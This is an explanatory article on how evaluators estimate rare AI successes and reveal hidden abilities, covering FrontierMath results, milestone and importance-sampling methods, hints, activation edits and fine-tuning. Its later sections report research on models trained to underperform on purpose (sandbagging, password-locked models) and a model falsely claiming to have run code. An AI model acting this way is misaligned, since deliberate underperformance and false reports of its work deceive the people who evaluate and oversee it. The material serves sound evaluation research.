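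In March, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times at its highest reasoning setting, and one run solved a problem that no model had solved before. The ten runs together solved 38% of Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro, the more expensive version, also scored 38%, but in a single run.

Some of the new solutions took unexpected routes. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work on one problem. On two problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone, models reached valid answers through numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. These all count as solutions, but they are weaker evidence that the models could carry out the intended reasoning.

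Other changes in the results came from the test itself. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records a tenfold increase in the token budget in November 2025, because models were increasingly running out of tokens. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one problem. It regraded the old runs and found that five models, including GPT-5 Pro, had solved it.

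GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位. The June revision had removed seven problems, leaving 41 private ones, and had corrected twelve. Part of the increase from 20 solved problems to 41 may therefore come from the corrections.

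Single-run scores were also close to the maximum. 量子位 reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% (40 of 41 problems) for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement rounds to 98%. Pantone, who also wrote the last problem, said the solution this time was quite close to the intended one. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

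OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, so its models could have had an unfair advantage. The available comparisons don't suggest one. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI kept private.

### One model's ceiling and the task's ceiling

The Tier 4 results show that a task that one generation of models never solves can be routine for the next, but not whether the older models would have solved it with enough attempts. GPT-5 Pro's success probability on the last problem might have been one in a million or zero, and GPT-6 Astra's success is equally compatible with both.

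More attempts may help little when a model makes the same mistake every time. One Tier 4 author thought models got a problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. If a model makes that assumption in nearly every run, a thousand runs may all fail. A later model that checks the assumption could succeed on its first attempt.

A harness can also enable the same model to solve more tasks. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with known human solutions. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888. A system based on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none for about $2,000. Other systems had solved all ten problems between them, so the Kimi K3 system's failures reflect its own limits rather than any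 impossibility in the tasks.

Such a comparison isn't possible for a problem that nobody has solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. An AI has a budget of $300 per conjecture to prove or disprove it in Lean, a language that lets software check the proof. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the four other AIs settled none.

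Adamczewski and Bloom fixed the problems and the budget in advance because public announcements of AI proofs usually leave out the failed attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Their results give a clear score for each AI at $300 per problem, but the other 66 problems have no reference solution to confirm that a proof or disproof exists. If one of the conjectures can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms that Lean uses, every AI's success probability on it is zero at any budget.

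## Can the chance of an unseen success be estimated from parts of the task?

A failed run still shows how far the agent got. If an agent sometimes completes the first half of a task, and sometimes completes the second half when it starts from there, it should occasionally do both in one run, even if nobody has seen that happen. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) used this idea to estimate how likely agents were to complete dangerous tasks. When no whole run succeeded, they turned to intermediate steps, then to help from a human expert, and finally to a known solution. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared estimates from the first two of these methods with agents' measured success rates.

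### The milestone method

A milestone is an intermediate state that, by assumption, every successful run passes through. The evaluator starts some runs at the beginning and counts how many reach the first milestone, starts others at the first milestone and counts how many reach the second, and so on. If the success rates of the m stages are p₁, p₂, …, pₘ, the estimate for the whole task is their product:

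p = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1/20, so that p = 1/400. An evaluator who makes 100 whole runs will see no success 78% of the time. About 95 of those runs fail in the first stage and give no information about the second. If the evaluator instead makes 100 runs from the start of each stage, they can expect about five successes per stage. Multiplying the two success rates gives an estimate of p that is zero only about 1% of the time. Its standard deviation is 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the whole runs, so its variance is about 9.5 times smaller.

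The milestone estimate never has the higher variance, as long as the assumption holds and each stage gets as many runs (n) as the whole task would. To see why, let xᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1, the average number of failures before a success at stage i. The two variances are

whole runs: (p²/n) · [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + xₘ) − 1]

milestones: p² · [(1 + x₁/n)(1 + x₂/n)…(1 + xₘ/n) − 1].

When the brackets are multiplied out, both expressions contain the same terms with a single x. Terms that multiply two or more x's are divided by n in the first expression and by n² or more in the second, so they are smaller for milestones. Højmark and colleagues prove the same result with an approximation that keeps only the single-x terms of the milestone variance.

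The comparison is fair if a failed run uses its whole budget. If the evaluator can stop a run as soon as it fails the first stage, 100 whole runs cost about half as much as the 200 milestone runs. The evaluator could then make about 190 whole runs for the same money, which would reduce the advantage in variance to a factor of five.

### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks in which each step needs the result of the previous one. In one, a scavenger hunt, the agent opens text files that each contain a puzzle leading to the next file. The agent used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, depending on the task. It had to submit its intermediate answers so that software could check every milestone.

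The researchers ran each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. For each later milestone, the agent continued from the text of one of its own successful runs of the previous milestone, picked at random, with the same number of messages left. The researchers graded the whole runs both strictly, requiring the agent to submit every intermediate answer correctly and in order, and on the final answer alone.

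| Task | Milestones | Whole runs, strict | Milestone estimate | Upper end of its 97.5% interval | Whole runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 30% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 40% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 20% | 17.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 72% | 66.6% | 75.3% | 76% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 38% | 31.7% | 39.8% | 48% |
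| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 46% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 79% |
| Food sales | 2 | 73% | 76.9% | 84.4% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 27% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 58% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 91% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% |

Under strict grading the estimates fitted well, with nine of the ten measured rates inside the interval. The exception was the agent script, a task to modify a small program, run it and modify it again. Its measured rate of 1% is a single success in 100 runs, which would happen about a quarter of the time even if the true rate were 0.3%, so the miss is weak evidence of an error. The estimate for this task also depended heavily on where the second stage started. Only seven runs passed the first stage, all with poor solutions, and the second stage started from those. Starting it from a reference solution instead raised the estimate from 0.1%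 to 4.3%.

When only the final answer counted, all ten estimates were below the measured rate, and seven of the measured rates lay above the interval. Two of the seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, missed by less than two points, which could be chance with 100 runs. The gaps for the agent script, the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon volume are much too large to be chance. The agent script also had by far the largest relative error, with a measured rate 30 times the estimate, and it is the only one of the ten tasks that resembles a zero-success task.

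### Why the estimates were too low

The milestone estimate leaves out every successful run that didn't follow the milestones. Some tasks can be done in several orders, such as filling in a crossword or, often, fixing the bugs in a large codebase. Agents also find routes nobody planned for. In one of the ten tasks, the expected solution used kilometers per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. An agent may also reach the right final answer after forgetting to submit an intermediate one.

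Agents can also skip a milestone by guessing. One intermediate question had only twelve possible answers. If an agent works out the answer in 5% of runs and otherwise picks one of the twelve at random, it has the right value in 5% + 95%/12 ≈ 13% of runs. Its chance of solving the task is then 2.6 times what a strict milestone estimate would give.

The method works best when a task can be completed in only one way. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, setting up a Bitcoin wallet, the agent has to download the software before creating a wallet, and create the wallet before generating an address. Few complex tasks have such a rigid order, and the method's estimates were too low even for the ten tasks in this experiment, which the researchers had picked because they were sequential.

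In a safety evaluation, underestimating the chance of success is the dangerous error. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its chance of completing some harmful task is below 1%. On a task like the agent script, the milestone method would give an estimate of 0.1% with an upper limit of 0.3%, so the developer would release a model that succeeds in about 3% of runs. A high milestone estimate is good evidence that an agent can do a task, but the estimate may be low only because the evaluator thought of the wrong route.

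### Starting states that are too good

The estimate can also be too high if the stages start from better states than the agent would reach by itself. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses results from ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. When each bug started from a correct version of the code, agents fixed 58.9% of them. When they had to build on their own earlier changes, they fixed 36.5%. Nearly half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs that the same agents could fix from the correct version.

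Peng and colleagues recommend testing the stages first, writing down the predicted success rate for the whole task, and then comparing it with the rate measured in whole runs. If an agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time, the prediction is 0.8⁴ = 41%. A measured rate of 10% would mean that something in the longer run makes the later repairs harder, such as damage from earlier edits or a distracting history. The check is least useful when success is rare, which is when it is most needed. If the prediction is 1/400 and 100 whole runs all fail, the prediction could be correct or far too high.

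Attempts can avoid unrealistic starting states by starting from states the agent reached itself. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that does this for agents that operate a desktop. In one example, the agent updates a record, prepares a report and exports it as a searchable PDF. After each milestone, the system saves the state of the software and the agent's context, and later attempts start from there. In principle, a chain of such attempts can produce a complete solution that the agent could also have produced in one run, which would show that p is above zero. But this system guides the agent on each subtask, so the agent's successes don't show what it would do alone.

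### Charging for an expert's help

If the agent never passes one of the milestones, the product is zero again. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses such all-zero records to derive limits on the risk over many attempts. Phuong and colleagues' next fallback was the expert best-of-N method. At each step the model proposes N possible actions, and software sorts them from most to least probable. A human expert goes down the list and picks the first action that seems likely to make progress.

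The expert's choice gives the agent information, and the method charges for it in bits. Choosing the i-th action costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, which corresponds to multiplying the estimated success probability by 1/(i(i + 1)):

| Position of the chosen action | Cost in bits | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1/12 |
| 16 | 8.1 | 1/272 |

The factors 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1 over an infinite list, so they can serve as a probability distribution over positions, but they are unrelated to how the agent behaves. Even if almost any action would work and the expert accepts the first one every time, each step halves the estimate, which falls below one in a million after 20 steps.

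The clearest case in the experiment was "double then double", in which the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result, and so on. The agent succeeded in 96% of whole runs, but the best-of-N estimate was 0.4%, which is the chance of getting eight first choices right, (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.4%. For freon volume, the estimate was 0.2% and the measured rate was 91%. The estimates were too low on all ten tasks and showed little relation to the measured rates.

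Højmark and colleagues also show that no table for converting bits to success rates could fix the method. An easy task may need fewer bits than a hard one. Each trivial step added to the easy task, such as printing "hello world" after the real work, adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate. With enough of these steps, both tasks need the same number of bits, but the agent still solves the easy one much more often, so the number of bits can't determine the success rate.

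At a very hard step, the method can instead overestimate the chance of success. The researchers used N = 16, so the smallest possible factor was 1/272, and they left failed attempts out of the average. If a useful action comes up only once in 10,000 samples, most attempts fail and aren't counted, while any attempt that finds the action gets a factor at least 37 times too high.

### The correct weight

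Statisticians have a standard way to correct for help of this kind, called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability that the agent produces a particular run x, and q(x) the probability that a modified agent, one that succeeds more often, produces the same run. Let s(x) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success probability of the original agent is then

p = Σ p(x) · s(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · s(x),

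where the sums cover all possible runs. The evaluator can therefore sample runs from the modified agent, give each success the weight p(x)/q(x), and average over all the runs, counting failures as zero.

For example, suppose a task requires an unusual command that the agent chooses once in 1,000 runs, after which it succeeds 20% of the time. The agent's success probability is 0.0002, so an evaluator would need about 5,000 runs to see one success. A modified agent that chooses the command half the time, and otherwise behaves the same, will succeed in about 10 of 100 runs. Each success has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/100 = 0.0002, which matches the original agent's success probability.

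The same reasoning gives the correct weight for an expert's choice. If a share u of the agent's actions at some step is useful, and the expert picks at random among the useful ones, each useful action becomes 1/u times as likely as before, so the correct weight is u. When 90% of actions are useful, this weight lowers the estimate by 0.15 bits, while best-of-N lowers it by at least 1 bit. An expert can estimate u by counting the useful actions among the N instead of stopping at the first. When the same researchers tried this, the estimate for "double then double" rose from 0.4% to 98%. For freon volume it reached only 24%, far below the measured 91%.

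### The probability of a known solution

The last fallback works even if the agent never takes a successful action. The evaluator feeds a reference solution to the model one token at a time, including any reasoning written between the commands. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the solution's next token. The product of these probabilities is the chance that the agent would write exactly this solution.

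The probability of the reference solution is only a lower bound on p, because p is the sum of the probabilities of all successful runs. The bound is usually far too low. If a solution has 1,000 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶. The model might still solve the task regularly with different wording, variable names or command order. If two phrasings work equally well in each of ten places, the same solution has 1,024 versions, and the bound includes only one of them.

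A positive result doesn't prove much either, since a model that samples from all tokens gives every finite text a positive probability. The method can still help compare two models on the same solution, or find the step where a model's probability drops sharply. It requires access to the model's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide.

### Importance sampling in language models

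Researchers have applied importance sampling to rare outputs of language models, mostly to measure risk. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

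They then altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model and reweighted the results. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to give about the same estimates. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of a small model to make a rare event more likely, with a penalty that kept it close to the original. In their main test, the event was that a given word or word fragment appears somewhere in a short text. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens, they needed about 1,100 samples to get within a factor of ten of the true value in 95% of repeats. Plain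 sampling would have needed about 92 million. Even counting the training, their method was more than 800 times as efficient. But for a sequence of three common words with a probability of about one in 400, the training made it roughly one-sixtieth as efficient as plain sampling.

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if the modified model can produce every successful output that the original can. In practice, it also has to produce them often enough. If training makes one route to success common but leaves another rare, most samples will come from the first route, and the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues warn that the sampled weights can look stable even when the samples miss a whole route. The milestone method has the same weakness.

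Long agent runs add another difficulty, because the weight of a run is the product of one ratio per token. If the original and modified models differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight is 1.6 after 50 tokens and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. An estimate with such weights depends almost entirely on a few runs, which the evaluator will probably never sample.

### Raising the bar in stages

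Engineers use a relative of the milestone method, called subset simulation, to estimate the chance of rare failures. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) applies it to electrical grids, where each test requires a costly simulation. The method needs a score that shows how close a sample came to the event. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe the procedure, which with round numbers goes as follows:

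1. Draw 100 random samples and score them.
2. Keep the best ten. The lowest score among them becomes the first threshold, which a random sample reaches about 10% of the time.
3. Make small random changes to the ten, accepting only changes that keep the score above the threshold, until there are 100 samples again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher thresholds until enough samples reach the event.

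If a tenth of the samples pass each of three thresholds and 30 of the final 100 samples reach the event, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003. This takes about 400 samples. With 400 plain samples, the chance of seeing the event at least once would be 11%.

Unlike the milestone method, this method doesn't require anyone to specify the route in advance, because any sample with a high enough score survives. The random changes in step 3 are also meant to keep the surviving samples representative of what would occur naturally, which isn't possible with a single reference solution. But the score has to rise on the way to success. If a route passes through low-scoring states, the method discards it early and the estimate will again tend to be too low.

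Eshra and colleagues used subset simulation to find prompts that make models write extremely long answers. They tested ten open-weight models as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 evaluations. The randomness came from the prompts, which they generated artificially, so their probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't show how often users would see such answers.

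*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied a similar method to the activations of very small models to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top choice. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Older methods that search for suitable inputs often found none and estimated exactly zero. The new method was often more accurate than the best older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. But when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could score better. That older method may be the better choice for an evaluator who wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability.

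These four experiments all dealt with single outputs or short texts. None estimated the success probability of an agent that works through a long task with tools. To estimate that, subset simulation would need a score that measures progress during a run.

### What a partial score can show

Many benchmarks already record a score of this kind, such as the share of tests passed or subgoals completed. According to *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, such scores distinguish an agent that nearly finishes from one that makes little progress. They can also predict success. In *JHiMA-WebRL* (2026), a study of web agents, the share of subgoals a run completed correlated moderately with its success.

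*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, June 2026) compared full and partial scores for 20 combinations of models and harnesses on 82 tasks that a research intern might do. Tasks had about six tests on average, and an agent passed a task only if it passed every test. On the tasks that an agent failed, it still passed between 52% and 66% of the tests on average, depending on the combination, so an agent that scores zero on a task has often done much of it correctly.

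Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models get closer to a full solution on the tasks they fail. Claude Opus 4.7 passed about 65% of the tests on its failed tasks, and Kimi K2.6 about 52%. But in one harness, Qwen3-Next-80B solved only 40% of the tasks and passed 61% of the tests on those it failed, while Kimi K2.6 solved 56% of the tasks and passed 52% of the tests on those it failed. This may be because a weaker model fails more of the easy tasks, where many of the tests are easy to pass.

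An agent can pass most of the tests and still be far from a solution. In one task, agents reviewed a paper with fabricated data, in which all the results ended in the same digits. Most agents found other flaws but missed this one, the flaw the task was designed to test. If an agent never thinks to look at the digits, its chance of success may be tiny even when it passes every other test.

Multiplying the pass rates of separate tests can also give a misleading estimate. Suppose a coding task has two tests and the agent passes each in half of its runs. If the results are independent, it passes both in 25% of runs. But if every change that makes one test pass makes the other fail, the agent never passes both, and more runs won't help. The agent passes an average of 50% of the tests in both cases, so an evaluator has to record which tests passed in each run to tell them apart.

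## Can hints, changed activations or fine-tuning reveal an ability that sampling misses?

Suppose an agent has missed fabricated data in a paper it reviewed. An evaluator could run it again with a hint to look at the last digits of the results. If the agent then finds the problem, it can do the rest of the work and lacked only the idea of checking those digits. If it still fails, something else is also preventing it from finding the problem.

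Evaluators can also go further than a hint by overwriting some of the numbers that the model computes while it reads the task, or by training the model on a few solved examples. Like a hint, either method can lead the agent to solve a task that it failed in every sample, but evaluators need further evidence to say what the agent would do without the help.

### Hints as a graded test

With a reference solution, an evaluator can reveal a little at a time and record when success appears. The most detailed version of this test comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. They used three kinds of hint, each with an adjustable strength H:

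- Truncation puts the first part of the solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of the words. At H = 0.3, the model can read 30% of them.
- Logit mixing uses a stronger model, for example one that has read the solution. Before drawing each token, the software adds H times the stronger model's token scores to those of the tested model.

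At H = 0, the model gets no help. As H increased, success rates rose along smooth S-shaped curves, even for models that scored near zero without hints. The shape of the curve depended on the kind of hint. Masking raised success steadily over the whole range, while truncation did little until the model had seen most of the solution. If an agent first succeeds after reading 70% of a solution, that percentage depends on the kind of hint as well as on the agent.

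Some models fail a problem even when the prompt contains its full worked solution. Under this condition, models in the Delphi family trained with less than 10^22 arithmetic operations solved at most 12% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Solutions don't always help agents either. For *InnovatorBench* (2025), researchers gave an agent the reference solutions to a set of AI research tasks. Its scores rose on tasks where the hard part is finding a good idea, such as designing a reward, but fell on tasks that involved constructing or filtering data, where the agent tried to copy a method that it couldn't code correctly.

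A success after a hint can also be luck. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 255 puzzles, 40 of which came with hints from the people who posted them. Removing the hints lowered the models' scores on those 40 by 10.5 and 15.0 percentage points, mostly on puzzles with at least two hints. The other 215 puzzles were the same in both tests, and the models' scores on them hardly changed, but 9 to 13 of these puzzles went from solved to unsolved and a similar number went the other way. An evaluator who adds a hint to a failed task and sees one success therefore needs new runs without the hint for comparison.

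The same caution applies to tests with few attempts per question. The *Kwai Keye-VL 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes using partial solutions as hints in reinforcement learning for a model that handles images and text. Without hints, the model failed all four attempts on about 26% of some 8,000 questions. That share fell as the hints came closer to a complete solution. But a model can easily fail four times by chance on a question it can solve, so some of these questions may not have needed a hint.

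### From success with a hint to success without one

Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest a version for agents, in which the evaluator replays the first part of a successful run and lets the agent continue from there. Let u be the chance that the agent would reach an equally good state unaided, and s the chance that it completes the task from such a state. Its unaided success probability p is then at least u × s.

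A hint test measures s but not u. Suppose the agent finishes in half of its runs after the replay. If it would reach the same point unaided in 2% of runs, p is at least 1%. If it would reach that point unaided in one run in a million and there is no other route, p is one in two million. To estimate u, the evaluator needs something like the milestone method and must accept all its assumptions.

Another approach is to measure success at several hint levels and extend the curve down to no hints (H = 0). Van Adrichem and colleagues did this for families of models. Using logit mixing, they fitted a curve to Delphi models trained with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computation. The curve predicted the largest model's unaided GSM8K score of 25.9% to within three points. A curve fitted only to the small models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low.

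This forecasts a larger model's average score well but provides little information about rare successes. The fitted curve levels off at a minimum of 2.5%, slightly above the weaker models' scores, so it can't distinguish a success rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

Hints also helped to rank weak models by their average success rates. Seven models had average success rates between 1.7% and 3.0% on a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and one hinted run per question ranked them about as accurately as six ordinary runs. But ranking the same models by pass@50 gave an almost unrelated order, with an agreement of 0.05 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A hint test that correctly ranks models by average success may therefore not show which model solves the most questions at least once.

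### Overwriting an activation

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which the next layer transforms. *Hard or Just Unreached?* tested whether changing one activation leads a model to answers that sampling misses.

They used four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, the harder MATH, and MMLU-Pro, which is multiple choice. They drew six ordinary samples per question and looked at the questions that all six had missed. Then they made altered runs, which worked as follows:

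1. The model reads the question as usual up to layer 26.
2. Software overwrites the activation of the question's last token. The five replacements were a list of zeros, two kinds of random numbers, the original numbers in shuffled order, and the activation of the marker that opens the text.
3. The model continues through the remaining layers and chooses the first token of its answer.
4. It writes the rest with greedy decoding, always taking the most likely token, and the software makes no further changes.

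A sixth run used greedy decoding without any replacement. The replacements contain no information about the answer, but they push the model towards a different opening, which can lead to a different solution.

Between them, the six runs solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the missed mathematics questions, depending on the model and benchmark. With the multiple-choice questions included, the range was 10% to 29%. The researchers conclude that sampling has a "persistent blind spot" and that some questions look too hard only because random samples don't reach the answer.

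One example is to count the ways to arrange ten plates (five blue, two red, two green and one orange) around a circular table without putting the green plates next to each other. There are 10!/(5! · 2! · 2! · 10) = 756 arrangements, and the green plates are adjacent in 168 of them, so the answer is 588. All six samples from Qwen-2.5-3B were wrong. The run with random numbers found 588, while the run with zeros treated every plate as different and got 282,240.

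But plain greedy decoding also found 588, so the unaltered model could already solve this problem. Ordinary sampling can produce the same solution, because it may draw the most likely token at every step. The example shows that six samples can miss a solution, but not that the model needs an altered activation to find it.

Another example may be a faulty question. As printed in the paper, it asks for the difference between two hourly wages, both between $10 and $13, but the answer key gives $20. Two altered runs matched the key, which is little evidence of a hidden ability.

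### Would six more samples have done as well?

Six samples can miss questions that the model sometimes solves. If its success rate on the missed questions were between 2% and 4%, six new ordinary samples would solve 11% to 22% of them, about the same share as the altered runs solved in mathematics.

The fairest comparison would be six fresh samples on the same questions. The researchers didn't make it, but an appendix shows how many questions remained unsolved after further ordinary samples. These are the results for GSM8K:

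| Model | Missed by six samples | Solved by two more samples | Solved by greedy decoding and two altered runs | Solved by greedy decoding and five altered runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 58 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83 | 8 | 12 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51 | 9 | 7 | 10 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 54 | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Total | 246 | 28 | 32 | 48 |

Two ordinary samples solved almost as many questions as greedy decoding and two altered runs together. The ordinary samples averaged 14 solved questions per run, compared with 8 for the full set of six runs, which solved 48 in total. Later samples would probably find fewer than 14, but six fresh samples would match that total if they averaged 8 each.

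The multiple-choice results are harder to interpret because the model can guess. With ten options, six independent random guesses have a 47% chance of including the correct answer.

The researchers also replaced one ordinary sample with one altered run, keeping the total number of runs the same. This solved an average of 1.66 more questions per 1,000. The gain came entirely from the multiple-choice benchmark, where it ranged from 4.4 to 7.0 questions per model. In mathematics, the gains and losses roughly canceled out.

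The study therefore gives good evidence that six failures are too few to call a question unsolvable, but not that altered activations reach answers that sampling can't. The researchers say their result concerns an edited model, not ordinary use. Most of the missed questions remained unsolved after two more runs with altered activations. The models are small enough that a few hundred more ordinary samples per missed question would be a practical way to test whether sampling can reach the same answers. The study doesn't cover agents, so it can't show whether changing one activation at the start would help with a long task.

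Adding random noise to a model's weights has given similarly unclear results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to hide skills on certain tasks. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% of its starting value on those tasks, and by 4% on tasks where the models weren't hiding anything. Picking the best of several noisy results tends to produce some gain by chance, so a small improvement doesn't show that a model has a hidden skill.

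### Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations

A model can score zero because it lacks a skill or because it withholds effort. To find out which methods can distinguish the two cases, researchers need models they know have a hidden skill. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by training them to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password by fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples).

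In programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. In a small experiment with models in which the skill had been hidden from the start of training, recovery took two to four times as many examples.

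*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to elicit password-protected skills from models. According to a summary of the paper, fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt or writing the start of the answer for the model worked fairly well. Activation steering, which pushes the model's activations in a chosen direction, was not effective.

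Taylor and colleagues also trained each model repeatedly on a single record of Claude solving a task from the benchmark being tested. This restored all the hidden performance in both models that were hiding skills, but it sometimes improved honest models too, two of which gained 10 percentage points on a benchmark. One model with a hidden skill gained 35 points on a set of hacking exercises, while the password raised its score by only 13, so the training did more than restore hidden performance.

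The clearest case is tic-tac-toe, where most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. The computer opponent always responded the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. The result therefore doesn't show that the models could play well before the demonstration.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as raising the probability of behavior the model can already reach, and creation as expanding what it can reach. Training on demonstrations can do either. Like the capability boundary, this definition needs a threshold for what counts as reachable.

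One way to separate the two is to measure how much the model has to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, do this in bits. Just before the model trains on an example for the first time, they calculate its surprise at the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives that answer. They add up the surprise over all n examples and subtract what the finished model would need for n new ones:

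EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i, L is the finished model's average surprise at a new example, and EDL stands for excess description length.

Suppose a model trains on 100 questions with four options each. At first it gives every option a probability of 25%, so its surprise is 2 bits per question. By the end, its surprise is 0.1 bits, which comes to 10 bits over 100 questions. If the first example causes the whole drop, the total surprise during training is 2 + 99 × 0.1 = 11.9 bits, and the EDL is 11.9 − 10 = 1.9 bits. If the surprise falls evenly over the 100 examples, the total is about 105 bits and the EDL is about 95. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the model absorbs 50 times as much information in the second.

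*Bits That Count* found across several model families and kinds of task that when a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example were often enough to elicit much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability took orders of magnitude more information.

Researchers can also train only a small part of the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one.

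Such tests often lack a comparison with something the model doesn't already do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes one. Earlier researchers had searched for prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B misbehave. They found some that led it to claim falsely that it had run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

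Kane and colleagues attached a small set of trainable weights to the model and trained 5% of them on examples of each behavior. This gave 64% of the score from training the whole set for the false claims, and 0% for the other two behaviors. Training the whole set taught the model all three, so training too many weights hides the difference between them.

These experiments concern behaviors the model could produce if asked, such as writing an angry reply. They don't show whether the method can distinguish a hidden hacking skill from a new one.

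Learning a task quickly doesn't prove that an agent already had the ability to do it. An agent with almost no chance of guessing a random 20-digit password can learn it from one demonstration and then log in every time, because the password contains only about 66 bits of information. An evaluator should therefore train the agent on different tasks from the one being tested and check that the demonstrations don't reveal the tested task's answer.

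An improvement on a different task still needs to be compared with a control. In experiments by Taylor and colleagues, one programming demonstration raised an honest model's score on a set of reasoning tasks by 10 points. The model that hid only its hacking skill did not improve at hacking after training on other kinds of task.

### How much help is fair?

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a skill if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself. In a test of translating French words, asking the model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

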